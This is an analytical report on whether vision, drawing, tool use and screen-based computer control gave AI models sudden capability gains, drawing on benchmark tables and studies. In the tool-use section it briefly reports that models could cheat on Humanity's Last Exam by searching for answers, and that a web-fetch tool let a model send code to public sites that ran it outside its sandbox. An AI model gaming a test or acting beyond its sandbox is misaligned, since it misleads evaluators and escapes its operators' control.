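Tong and colleagues ran a similar test in which they trained each model on 100 billion tokens. They trained one model entirely on questions about images. The others got 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion of ordinary text, unlabelled video or captioned images, and all of them did better than the first. The researchers got a similar result when they trained models to predict the next view from a moving robot's camera. General video helped more than extra navigation data, and performance levelled off once navigation data made up about 1% of the mix.

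Text-only training in reasoning can also improve a model's performance on image tasks. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, trained Gemma 3 12B, which could already process images, on 260,000 worked examples written only in text. It improved on both of the Korean image benchmarks they tried. The benefits were strong on tasks that need reasoning but limited on simple factual questions. *Mage-VL* (2026) describes replacing one stage of training on visual questions with maths and programming problems in text, before a final stage of reinforcement learning with images. The model averaged 54.28% on 24 image benchmarks, higher than with the usual training recipe.

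One would expect this if many visual tests measure two skills at once. To solve a geometry problem, a model has to read the diagram and then do the geometry. Text-only training can improve the second step without improving the model's vision.

### What a model loses when sight comes late

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested the effect of adding vision later in training. It used one trillion tokens and started the visual training after 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of pure text. The later visual training began, the worse the models did on nearly every visual measure. Their language improved a little with a longer text phase, but that benefit had levelled off by 600 billion tokens.

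Starting later also meant training on fewer images. A model trained on both text and images from the start saw about 500 billion tokens of visual data, while one that started on images after 800 billion tokens of text saw only 100 billion. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison, giving every model 200 billion tokens of mixed training after its text phase. Models with a longer text phase gave less attention to the image, and the parts of the network reserved for images were less active. The researchers call this "vision laziness". A model that is already good at language can often guess the answer from the wording of a question, so it gains less from learning to use the image. This would help explain why capable models sometimes make basic mistakes about what is in a picture.

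Late fusion can also damage a model's language ability. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) compared language models with versions of them that developers had fitted with image encoders. The original sometimes did better on text-only problems. The version with the encoder would often start correctly, then miscopy a number or drop a condition.

The researchers tried to restore the lost ability without retraining. They gave the original language model the same questions and answers with and without the worked reasoning, and recorded the average difference in its internal activity. They then added that difference to one layer of the version that can process images. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 66.6% to 68.3% for one model and from 67.8% to 69.0% for another. On the three benchmarks with images, the gains averaged only about one point,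 but the added difference came from a model that had never processed an image.

### When drawing helps a model think

The best argument for the other side involves models that can produce images as well as read them. People often solve spatial problems by sketching or picturing them, and a model that reasons only in words can't do that.

Learning to draw doesn't seem to help a model much by itself, but it can help the model learn from later training. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, it had no clear effect on how well models answered questions about pictures. A more detailed experiment used computer-generated scenes of simple coloured shapes. The researchers removed every mention of yellow, for example, from the captions and questions, but left yellow objects in the drawing exercises. When asked about yellow objects, the model did no better than one that had never seen the colour.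 But once the researchers put yellow back into the questions, the model that had drawn it learned to recognise it faster. Across the colours and shapes tested, its accuracy during this further training was 13 to 27 percentage points higher on average.

Drawing helps more when the model does it while working on a problem. In *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL, an open model, on seven kinds of puzzle. Some versions reasoned only in words, and others drew a picture of the situation after each step.

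| Task | Did drawing help? |
| --- | --- |
| Finding where the holes are after someone folds, punches and unfolds a sheet of paper | Yes |
| Tracking objects that are added, removed or recoloured | Yes |
| Predicting where a bouncing ball ends up | Yes |
| Working out how a stack of cubes looks from another side | Yes |
| Judging positions in real scenes from several photographs | Only for some kinds of question |
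| Solving a maze | No |
| Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a grid | No |

Wu and colleagues explain the pattern with a result from information theory. A picture drawn partway through a puzzle can reduce a model's uncertainty about its next step by no more than the information the picture gives about the puzzle's state or the information about that state that the step requires, whichever is smaller. In a 5-by-5 maze, the state is just the current position, which is one of 25 possibilities (less than 5 bits) and can be expressed well in words. The outline of a half-unfolded sheet of paper is much harder to describe.

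The team also checked whether BAGEL already tracked its position in the maze. They masked all the coordinates in its written reasoning and trained a small network to recover them from the model's internal activity. After BAGEL had trained on mazes, the recovery was almost perfect, so a drawing would have given it no new information.

With the cubes, the models that used words had to write the unseen view as a grid of characters and got almost none right, while the drawn views scored above 50%. On paper folding, the drawing version matched the verbal one with less than a quarter as many training examples. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the many images and videos in BAGEL's earlier training, which show how objects look as they turn and fold. Reinforcement learning improved both versions but didn't close the gap.

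This is good evidence that an extra modality can improve reasoning, but it covers only spatial problems that came with pictures. It doesn't suggest that a model that can draw will be better at law or algebra. The researchers also trained the model separately on each task, with examples that showed it what to draw. Wu and colleagues review earlier tests of models without such training. Those tests gave mixed results, and in one of them drawing sometimes lowered accuracy.

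### What changed when developers released models that could see

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives exam results for GPT-4 and for a version without vision. GPT-3.5, the previous model, took only text.

| Exam (maximum score) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without vision | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform Bar Exam (400) | 213 | 298 | 298 |
| LSAT, for law schools (180) | 149 | 161 | 163 |
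| SAT maths (800) | 590 | 690 | 700 |
| GRE quantitative (170) | 147 | 157 | 163 |
| GRE verbal (170) | 154 | 165 | 169 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local exam (60) | 24 | 38 | 36 |
| AMC 10, school maths contest (150) | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| AMC 12, school maths contest (150) | 30 | 48 | 60 |

GPT-4 without vision already showed most of the improvement over GPT-3.5. The version with vision scored six points higher on the quantitative part of the GRE, which includes questions about charts. It also scored four points higher on the verbal part, which has no pictures, and two points lower in chemistry. In the two maths contests, where a correct answer is worth six points, it got one fewer right in one and two more in the other. Overall, vision seems to have helped a little at most, and much of the variation looks like chance. OpenAI has not published enough about the two versions to show that they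 differed only in vision.

Later releases can be compared by their ECI scores, which come from Epoch AI.

| Release | ECI | 90% interval | Image input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | Demonstrated at launch, but not generally available |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 126.0 | 120.9 to 127.4 | Only in a separate preview version |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 127.6 | 123.0 to 128.8 | Yes |
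| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 | Yes |

GPT-4 was the first of these models that could take images, but most people couldn't use the feature until OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in September 2023. Developers got a preview version that November, and the main GPT-4 Turbo model gained image input in April 2024. The score rose by 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, well below the 6 points a year that was normal for models of this type, so there is no sign of a jump.

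The test is weak, though. The intervals overlap so much that they could hide a real gain of several points. The index also consists largely of text-based tests, which don't measure sight, so it can show only whether sight improved a model's other abilities.

Meta built Llama 3.2 90B by attaching an image encoder and extra layers to Llama 3.1 70B, leaving the language model's own weights unchanged. Its ability with text should therefore have stayed the same, and the two models' general scores are nearly identical, at 125.7 and 125.5. The gain was almost entirely a wider range of tasks, such as reading a photographed receipt.

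Size and training explain Claude 3 Opus's higher score than Claude 2.1 better than sight does. Claude 2.1 took only text and scored 118.3. Claude 3 Opus, released about three months later, could also take images and scored 126.5. But Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the new family, could take images too, and it scored 117.5, slightly less than Claude 2.1.

Text-only models also went on to set records. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which produced the clearest recent jump in the index, could not process images at release. DeepSeek-R1, another text-only reasoning model, scored 139.7 in January 2025, about ten points above the latest GPT-4o.

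### How well models see now

More than three years after GPT-4, sight is still one of the least reliable abilities of leading models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This is partly because 58% of the questions include images, but models still went wrong at least twice as often on questions with an image as on those without. Extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

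The exam makes models' vision look worse than it is, because it includes only questions that at least one model in a panel got wrong. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The people who checked the original questions averaged 91%.

To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and asked each one several times. They estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five models averaged 86%. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would manage this only 0.97^16, or 61%, of the time. The mistakes must therefore be concentrated in particular questions that the models repeatedly get wrong.

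Harder tests show larger gaps. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best score was 45.3% for recognising text in images and 50.0% for visual reasoning. Eight models tried each of its 2,876 questions three times, and for 62% of the counting questions, no model answered correctly in any attempt. The researchers later added GPT-6 Astra, which came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but was behind another model at judging colours.

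*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures by 24 models on puzzles that call for intuition about a scene. It attributed 53% to errors in perception and 41% to errors in inferring something the picture doesn't show directly, such as a hidden object. Only 5% came from faulty logic. The most common specific mistake was missing the one visual clue that mattered. Similar weaknesses affect models that have to click on the right part of a screen or guide a robot.

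In the experiments on timing, the models that trained on images from the start saw much better than those that began late, but their language scores were slightly lower. They had also trained on less text, about 500 billion tokens against as many as 900 billion, which could have cancelled out a small benefit from sight, but a large one should still have been visible. This is rough evidence against the argument that sight hasn't brought a jump because models still see so poorly. If that were the reason, models with better sight should already show some advantage in other areas.

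## What do tools add to a model's capability?

Web search or the ability to run code can double a model's score on one test and barely change its score on another. Most of the measured benefit is a one-time increase in scores on tasks that suit the tool. Reinforcement learning can make that increase much larger, but there is little evidence that tools alone have sped up progress.

### How a tool call works

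A model calls a tool by writing a request, which its scaffold carries out. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) prints a set of instructions telling the model that it may write Python code between two markers, and that a sandbox (an isolated computer) will run the code and return the output as text between two other markers.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, show a small model, Qwen3-8B, using such a tool on a contest problem. A polygon has *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of a different length *b*, and its corners lie on a circle of radius *a* + *b*. For how many pairs of *m* and *n*, each up to 100, can such a polygon exist? The model first reasoned in words until it reached an equation, in which *x* stands for *a*/(*a* + *b*):

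*m* · arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* · arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π

The model then wrote a short program to check all 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs for a solution with *x* between 0 and 1. The scaffold ran the program and added the output, 940, to the model's input. The model gave 940 as its answer.

A mathematician could get the same number without a computer. The equation has a solution exactly when one of *m* and *n* is below 6 and the other is above 6, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. The program let the model skip that argument, but the model still had to find the equation.

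Early models needed special training to use tools. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT learned from about 6,200 human demonstrations to answer questions using a web browser. In 2023, Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes how researchers also taught models to write programs instead of calculating in words, then built agents that write, run, test and revise code. One of these agents, SWE-agent (2024), gives a model commands for searching and editing a software project.

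### The same model with and without tools

The most direct evidence comes from giving one model the same test with and without tools. In September 2026, Anthropic published several such pairs of scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Other pairs come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 specialist questions that are meant to be hard to answer with a quick search. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 reports that model's scores. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives the scores for the earlier Mythos Preview, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists the scores DeepSeek published for its own model.

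| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools | Likely source of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | ArXivMath (research mathematics) | 91.3% | 93.9% | Exact calculation |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | HLE | 42.7% | 60.0% | Looked-up facts, some calculation |
| Claude Mythos Preview | HLE | 56.8% | 64.7% | Looked-up facts, some calculation |
| Claude Mythos 5 | HLE | 59.0% | 64.5% | Looked-up facts, some calculation |
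| Claude Fable 5.1 | Chartography (reading unusual charts) | 42.6% | 86.2% | Enlarging and measuring |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | BenchCAD (rebuilding machine parts) | 0.437 | 0.843 | Checking and retrying |

Tools added little in mathematics. Mythos 5.1 tried each of ArXivMath's 49 problems four times, and its correct answers rose from 179 out of 196 without tools to 184 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

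The largest gains came on tests of vision, where even leading models are still weak. For Chartography, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the image file, a place to run code and a cropping tool, so it could enlarge part of a wind diagram or measure a curve with a program instead of estimating by eye. In BenchCAD, the model is given images of a machine part from several sides and writes a program that builds the part in 3D. The score is the volume shared by the model's shape and the original, divided by the total volume they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. With tools, the model can render its attempt, compare it with the original and correct it.

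Better tools don't fix every visual problem. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models code execution and image inspection tools for 161 tasks about scientific images, and the best model scored 64%. Models often inspected an image at length and still answered wrongly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% and 59%).

The HLE scores combine web search with code execution, so they don't isolate the effect of either. Search could also let a model cheat by finding the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the exam, has another Claude model read the transcripts, and marks answers wrong when it confirms cheating. When Anthropic (2026) improved this check for Claude Opus 4.6, it found three more cases, which lowered the score only from 53.1% to 53.0%. Cheating of the kind Anthropic can detect therefore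 doesn't explain the gains.

Anthropic also had to restrict the tool that fetches web pages. The tool was intended for reading, but in internal testing Anthropic found that a model free to make up web addresses could also use it to act on the outside world, by sending its own code to public websites that would run the code outside the sandbox.

### Why a short program can do so much

Lin and Xu prove that a code tool increases the range of answers a model can realistically produce. A model can always ignore the tool, so it can still produce anything it could before. To show that it can also produce more, they imagine a problem whose answer is a string of *m* random bits that only the tool can compute. A model without the tool has to guess, and is right with probability 2^−*m*, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

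Few real problems look like this, so their second argument, about the number of tokens a solution needs, matters more in practice. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, whereas a model that checks them in words has to write something about each one. In the polygon problem, even ten tokens for each pair would come to 100,000, about six times the 16,384 that Lin and Xu allowed for an answer, so a text-only model would need a cleverer method.

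In one study, models could try each problem up to 256 times, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. On 512 very hard contest problems, the model with a Python tool solved 82.0% and the text-only model 68.4%. The tool seemed to help even on problems that depend on abstract insight, where the lead was about 9 percentage points. In some of these, the model used code to test a guess on a few cases before trying to prove it. However, *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) compared four types of mathematics problem and found that code barely helped with geometry.

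Lin and Xu's comparison is flawed because the model with the tool had also gone through reinforcement learning, while the text-only model was the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Earlier research makes it less likely that reinforcement learning alone explains the result. In that research, it mostly made text-only models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, and versions without it often caught up after enough attempts. The model with the tool stayed ahead even at 256 attempts.

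### Converting the gains into training compute

It is hard to compare 10 points on a mathematics test with 10 points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed to get the same improvement by training a bigger model:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed to reach the new score without the tool ÷ compute actually used

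Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. On those tests, tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power would have. Toolformer's translation tool did not improve its translation. Teaching the model to use its tools took about 0.1% as much computing power as its original training.

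If a developer quadruples its training compute every year, a gain equivalent to using 20 times as much training compute matches about 2.2 years of growth (log 20 ÷ log 4). This applies only to the tests in question, because a larger training run would usually improve many other skills too.

The figures for WebGPT are harder to interpret. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 13, because giving the model eight times as many browsing demonstrations helped more than enlarging it from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion. This compares more browsing practice with less, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding a browser. The gain was over 220 on a test of truthfulness, but there WebGPT also wrote several answers and a second model picked the best, which may account for much of the improvement.

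Scaffolds can produce large gains without new training. With a scaffold that let it explore and test several solutions, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that achieving the same gain through training would take more than 10 times as much training compute, but the scaffold used about 80 times as much computing power for each answer.

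Compute-equivalent gain has no meaningful value when a tool makes a new task possible. Davidson and colleagues describe a system built on GPT-4 that planned chemical syntheses and carried them out with laboratory robots. More training couldn't have allowed GPT-4 to do this without a connection to the equipment, so no amount of training compute is equivalent to adding the tool.

Later studies of coding agents usually report percentage points instead, which still allow a rough comparison of the gains from better scaffolds and better models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on fixing real bugs in open-source software. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, or 24 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a range of 20 points. A good choice of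 scaffold could therefore raise the score almost as much as that model upgrade did. The range may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the survey doesn't separate them.

### How much the interface matters to coding agents

Elaborate scaffolds now seem to add little to success rates on that test. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of Python, scored 76.8%, while the much more complex OpenHands scored 77.6%. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that an agent can't work without tools, but that a few basic ones, such as a command line and a way to read and write files, quickly raise its success rate. It proposes that further work on the scaffold mainly improves safety and convenience, though harder tasks may need more support.

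If the pattern holds, a model's capability should jump when it first gets a basic action modality and improve much less with later refinements.

Scaffolds still have a large effect on how many tokens a model uses. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) ran five models in seven scaffolds on one programming task. In the most extreme case, a model completed the task in two scaffolds but used 2.4 million tokens in one, 139 times as many as in the other. Token use depended much less on whether the model reached its tools through a command line or through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to other software.

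### Which models gain most

Tools may not help a weak model, which may fail to call a tool when it needs one, write code that crashes, or use the result incorrectly. Davidson and colleagues cite Toolformer among the techniques that work only once a model is large enough.

A very strong model may also gain little, because it has few failures left to fix. Suppose a model solves a share *s* of problems alone, and the tool fixes a share *u* of the rest. The gain is then (1 − *s*) × *u*:

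| Hypothetical model | Solves alone | Failures the tool fixes | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 10% | 5% | 4.5 |
| Middling | 40% | 50% | 30 |
| Strong | 90% | 60% | 6 |

On HLE, tools fixed a net 30% of DeepSeek's failures, 18% of Mythos Preview's and 13% of Mythos 5's. Stronger models may already know most of what a search would find, so the questions they still miss are harder to look up. The companies may also have used different tools and checks for cheating. On Chartography, Anthropic tested three Claude models, and tools fixed 75% or 76% of each one's failures. Opus 5, the weakest of the three without tools, therefore gained the most points, rising from 29.6% to 83.0%.

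Even fairly weak models can benefit if the task is easy enough. *AgentSynth* (2025) found that adding planning and self-checking to computer-operating agents roughly doubled the success rates of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 at the easiest difficulty level. So the claim that weak models gain little applies mainly to models that can't yet use the tool at all, or to tasks far beyond them.

It isn't clear whether the best models will come to depend less on their scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on multi-step questions. On the harder questions, Anthropic's strongest model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, although the researchers had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Only Claude models did better with several agents working together, so how a developer trains a model may matter more than how capable it is.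 By contrast, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports results consistent with stronger models increasingly working out useful procedures for themselves.

Scaffolds will probably continue to add some capability, however well developers train the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) concludes that training can't fully transfer a scaffold's benefits to a model of the same size working without one. Part of the reason is that a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token.

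More tools can also give a model more ways to make mistakes. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) had people set their own tasks for computer agents. Agents with extra tools did well on scripted tests but often did worse on these tasks, because they chose the wrong tool or used it badly.

### Did tools or reinforcement learning speed up progress?

Tools could change the rate of progress if each new model used them better than the last. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth in METR's time horizons partly to better tool use, along with better reasoning, reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes. They read transcripts of 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. Repeating an action that hadn't worked caused 12 of GPT-4's failures and two of o1's. Poor planning or choice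 of tool caused four of GPT-4's failures and six of o1's, although o1's failures came on harder tasks. Both models had tools, so access to tools can't explain the difference. The later model was better at recovering from mistakes, which probably helps with much more than tool use.

*ReTool* (2025) separates tool access from reinforcement learning more directly. It tested versions of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest, the AIME, and repeated the test 32 times:

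| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| With a code tool | 40.9% | 67.0% |

Reinforcement learning alone added 13.3 points and the tool alone added 14.2. If the effects were independent, the two together would have scored about 54% if we add the points, or 56% if we multiply the odds of success. Together they scored 67.0%, so each made the other more useful.

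The split is only approximate, because the three improved versions were all first trained on worked examples and the original model was not. Those examples may account for part of the gains. The benefit was smaller on the 2025 contest, where the model with both reinforcement learning and the tool scored 49.3%, compared with 36.7% for reinforcement learning alone and 34.5% for the tool alone.

Training a model to use tools more often doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Lin and Xu rewarded their model for running code earlier in its answers. Its average rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and it first used code after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, but its accuracy didn't change.

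WeirdML is the programming test on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. Either the lack of tools or the lack of suitable training could explain that result, so it doesn't settle the question.

A better test would track the scores of successive models both with and without tools. In the few available pairs, tools don't clearly change the rate of improvement. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the failure rate on Chartography fell from 63.4% to 57.4% without tools and from 15.8% to 13.8% with them, relative reductions of 9% and 13%. On HLE, Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview without tools and 0.2 points lower with them. These comparisons cover only a few months, and Anthropic may have changed its settings between the two HLE tests.

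The September 2024 jump is stronger evidence that training can raise capability without tools, because OpenAI's first reasoning models could neither browse the web nor run code at release. Models can also get far in mathematics without tools. On ArXivMath without tools, Mythos 5.1 scored 25 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a gap about ten times as large as Mythos 5.1's gain from having tools.

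However, a test without tools can miss their effect on training. During reinforcement learning, developers often run a model's code to see whether it works, and reward the model if it does. This training could improve the model's reasoning even when it later answers without running code. If so, code execution may have contributed to the faster progress since 2024, and comparing finished models with and without tools wouldn't detect that contribution.

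## What happened when models began to operate computers through the screen?

The best AI model could complete about one in eight simple computer tasks in 2024 and about six in seven by August 2026. Most of this progress was fast but fairly steady. The clearest sudden gain came when researchers took a model that could plan tasks but clicked in the wrong places, and added a second model that found the right place to click. Together, the two models completed more than twice as many tasks as the planning model alone.

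### The loop of looking and clicking

Controlling a screen combines a perceptual modality with an action modality. The scaffold takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input, along with the user's request. The model outputs an action as text, such as an instruction to click 812 pixels from the left edge and 440 from the top. The scaffold carries out the action, waits a few seconds for the screen to change, and takes another screenshot. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or reaches the step limit.

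A model that can operate a computer through the screen can in principle use almost any program made for people, including programs with no interface for other software. But it has to find each button in a screenshot and give its position precisely, and it can't see what happens between screenshots.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this ability, has 369 tasks on a Linux computer with ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. One task is to turn the background of an image green without changing the object in front. According to Epoch AI, the median task takes a person about two minutes and six actions. When the model stops, a program checks only the final state of the computer, such as the contents of a saved file. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and the model passes those by reporting that they can't be done.

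### From 12% to 86%

On the original test, people completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.2%. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a repaired version that the group running the test released in July 2025, after addressing about 300 reported problems. These included websites that had changed or started to block bots, ambiguous instructions, and scoring programs that rejected correct answers.

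The table shows the highest score recorded by each date. The October 2024 figure comes from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended*, and the later ones come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results. In a multi-part agent, one model typically plans while another finds the place to click. Some of these agents also run code, or make several attempts and choose the best.

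| By | Version of the test | Best single model | Best multi-part agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | Original | 12.2% | – |
| October 2024 | Original | 22.0% | – |
| August 2025 | Repaired | 43.9% | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Repaired | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| March 2026 | Repaired | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| May 2026 | Repaired | 80.4% | 83.6% |
| August 2026 | Repaired | 86.0% | 90.2% |

Multi-part agents passed the human score in December 2025, and single models passed it in April 2026. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) describes the best agents as better than the human baseline. However, that baseline comes from college students who took the flawed original test, and some of them were probably learning the programs as they went. People who knew the software would probably do better on the repaired version.

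The official results also leave out some strong models. Anthropic reported a score of 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, according to the trade publication R&D World (2026). The best single-model score therefore hardly changed between April and August. One likely reason is that scores had little room to rise, since Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks.

### Was any step a jump?

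The largest increase among single models on the repaired test was from 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 62.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. XLANG Lab's official results include both models and their predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at three different step limits.

| Step limit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Size of last jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
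| 15 | 27.1% | 31.2% | 42.9% | 3 months |
| 50 | 35.8% | 43.9% | 58.1% | Under 1 month |
| 100 | 35.6% | 41.4% | 62.9% | 6 months |

The last column gives each jump in months of progress at the earlier rate. With 100 steps, for example, the score rose by 5.8 points in the 84 days between the first two models. At that rate, Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 50.9% when it came out 138 days later. It scored 12 points higher, which is about six months of progress at that rate. With 50 steps, its score was almost exactly on trend.

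The estimates are rough because only two models set the earlier rate, and each score comes from a single run, which chance could easily shift by two or three points. Even the largest estimate is no bigger than the jump that came with reasoning models. Sonnet 4.5 may have gotten better at using long runs, because going from 50 steps to 100 added 4.8 points to its score but nothing to the scores of the two earlier models.

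The test setup can produce much larger differences than this. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 added 20 points to Sonnet 4.5's score, about as much as the improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Someone comparing an old 15-step score with a new 100-step score could easily mistake the effect of the higher limit for a breakthrough.

Changes to the tasks matter less for the later scores. Between the July 2025 repair and Epoch AI's review of the test, XLANG Lab altered about 10% of the instructions. Even if every change had made an impossible task solvable, the changes would explain only about 10 of the 42 points between Sonnet 4's score and Claude Fable 5's 86.0%. The earlier rise from 22.0% to 43.9% is harder to interpret because the repair changed most of the tasks.

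Not all of the gain came from better use of the screen, either. Epoch AI found that a model could do about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30% with short programs. Epoch also saw Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets by script, even though its scaffold included no separate tool for running code. Better programming would therefore raise the score too.

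Models were bad at operating computers through the screen when they first tried, and took about two years to reach the human baseline.

### Two years behind software

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared computer use with other skills. To extend its time horizons beyond software without running new experiments, METR took published scores on nine existing benchmarks and assumed that

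chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

where *h* is the model's time horizon, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it set *β* to 0.6, the average for its software tasks, and searched for the horizon that would reproduce each score.

If every task took a person two minutes and a model completed 40% of them, the formula would give a horizon of 2 × 2^(ln(0.4/0.6)/0.6), or about 1.25 minutes. METR used the actual spread of task lengths and lengthened the human times to allow for the tasks that people failed.

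Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Those for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate, although self-driving, another field METR studied, improved much more slowly. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). At one doubling every four months, that is about 23 months of growth, so METR put computer use roughly two years behind. At one doubling every seven months, the longer-run pace for software, the lag would be more than three years.

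Later scores fit the finding about growth. With *β* still at 0.6, the rise from 43.9% for Sonnet 4 to 86.0% for Fable 5 is about 3.4 doublings of the horizon. The models came out about 13 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every four months. This is only a rough check, because METR warns that the method can be badly wrong when a horizon is far from the length of a typical task in the test.

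METR also cautioned that the leaderboards mixed results from different scaffolds, and that it had data on too few skills with such short time horizons to tell whether they usually catch up or stagnate. It added that benchmarks probably overstate AI capabilities in general, since developers can train models on any task that a program can score.

If METR is right, a model's skill in a new modality can start far behind its other skills and then improve at about the same pace. In 2025, models could solve hour-long programming problems, but being able to use a mouse did not immediately let them do hour-long office work.

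### Did bad clicking hide an ability that models already had?

Poor clicking might explain some of the gap. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts at OSWorld tasks and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. Models often wrote a detailed, correct plan and then missed the button, which suggests an overhang of planning ability that they couldn't fully use without more accurate clicking.

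If bad clicks had been the only mistakes in those attempts, fixing them would have raised the best score from 12.2% to about 78% (12.2 + 0.75 × 87.8), above the human baseline. That is an upper limit, because a failed attempt can contain several mistakes.

The official results include a more direct test. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, completed 9.1% of the tasks with 15 steps and 23.0% with 100. Researchers combined it with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate things on a screen. The pair completed 42.4% with 15 steps and 51.0% with 100, without running code or getting a text description of the screen. Locating things more accurately therefore eliminated a net 37% of o3's failures with 15 steps and 36% with 100, about half of what one might expect from the 75% figure.

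The 28-point gain with 100 steps is good evidence of an overhang in o3. It required no retraining and equals about a year of progress at the rate of improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4. The multi-part agent may also have prompted o3 differently, so Jedi-7B may not account for the whole gain.

Other models had less latent ability. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model that can process images, scored 5.0% in July 2025. OpenCUA-7B, about a tenth of its size, scored 28.2%, and XLANG Lab credits OpenCUA-7B's success mainly to training on recordings of people using computers. Inaccurate clicking also doesn't easily explain why METR found similarly short time horizons on WebArena, a test of website tasks in which models could read the page's underlying code. In a January 2026 post, METR attributes the gap partly to poor perception.

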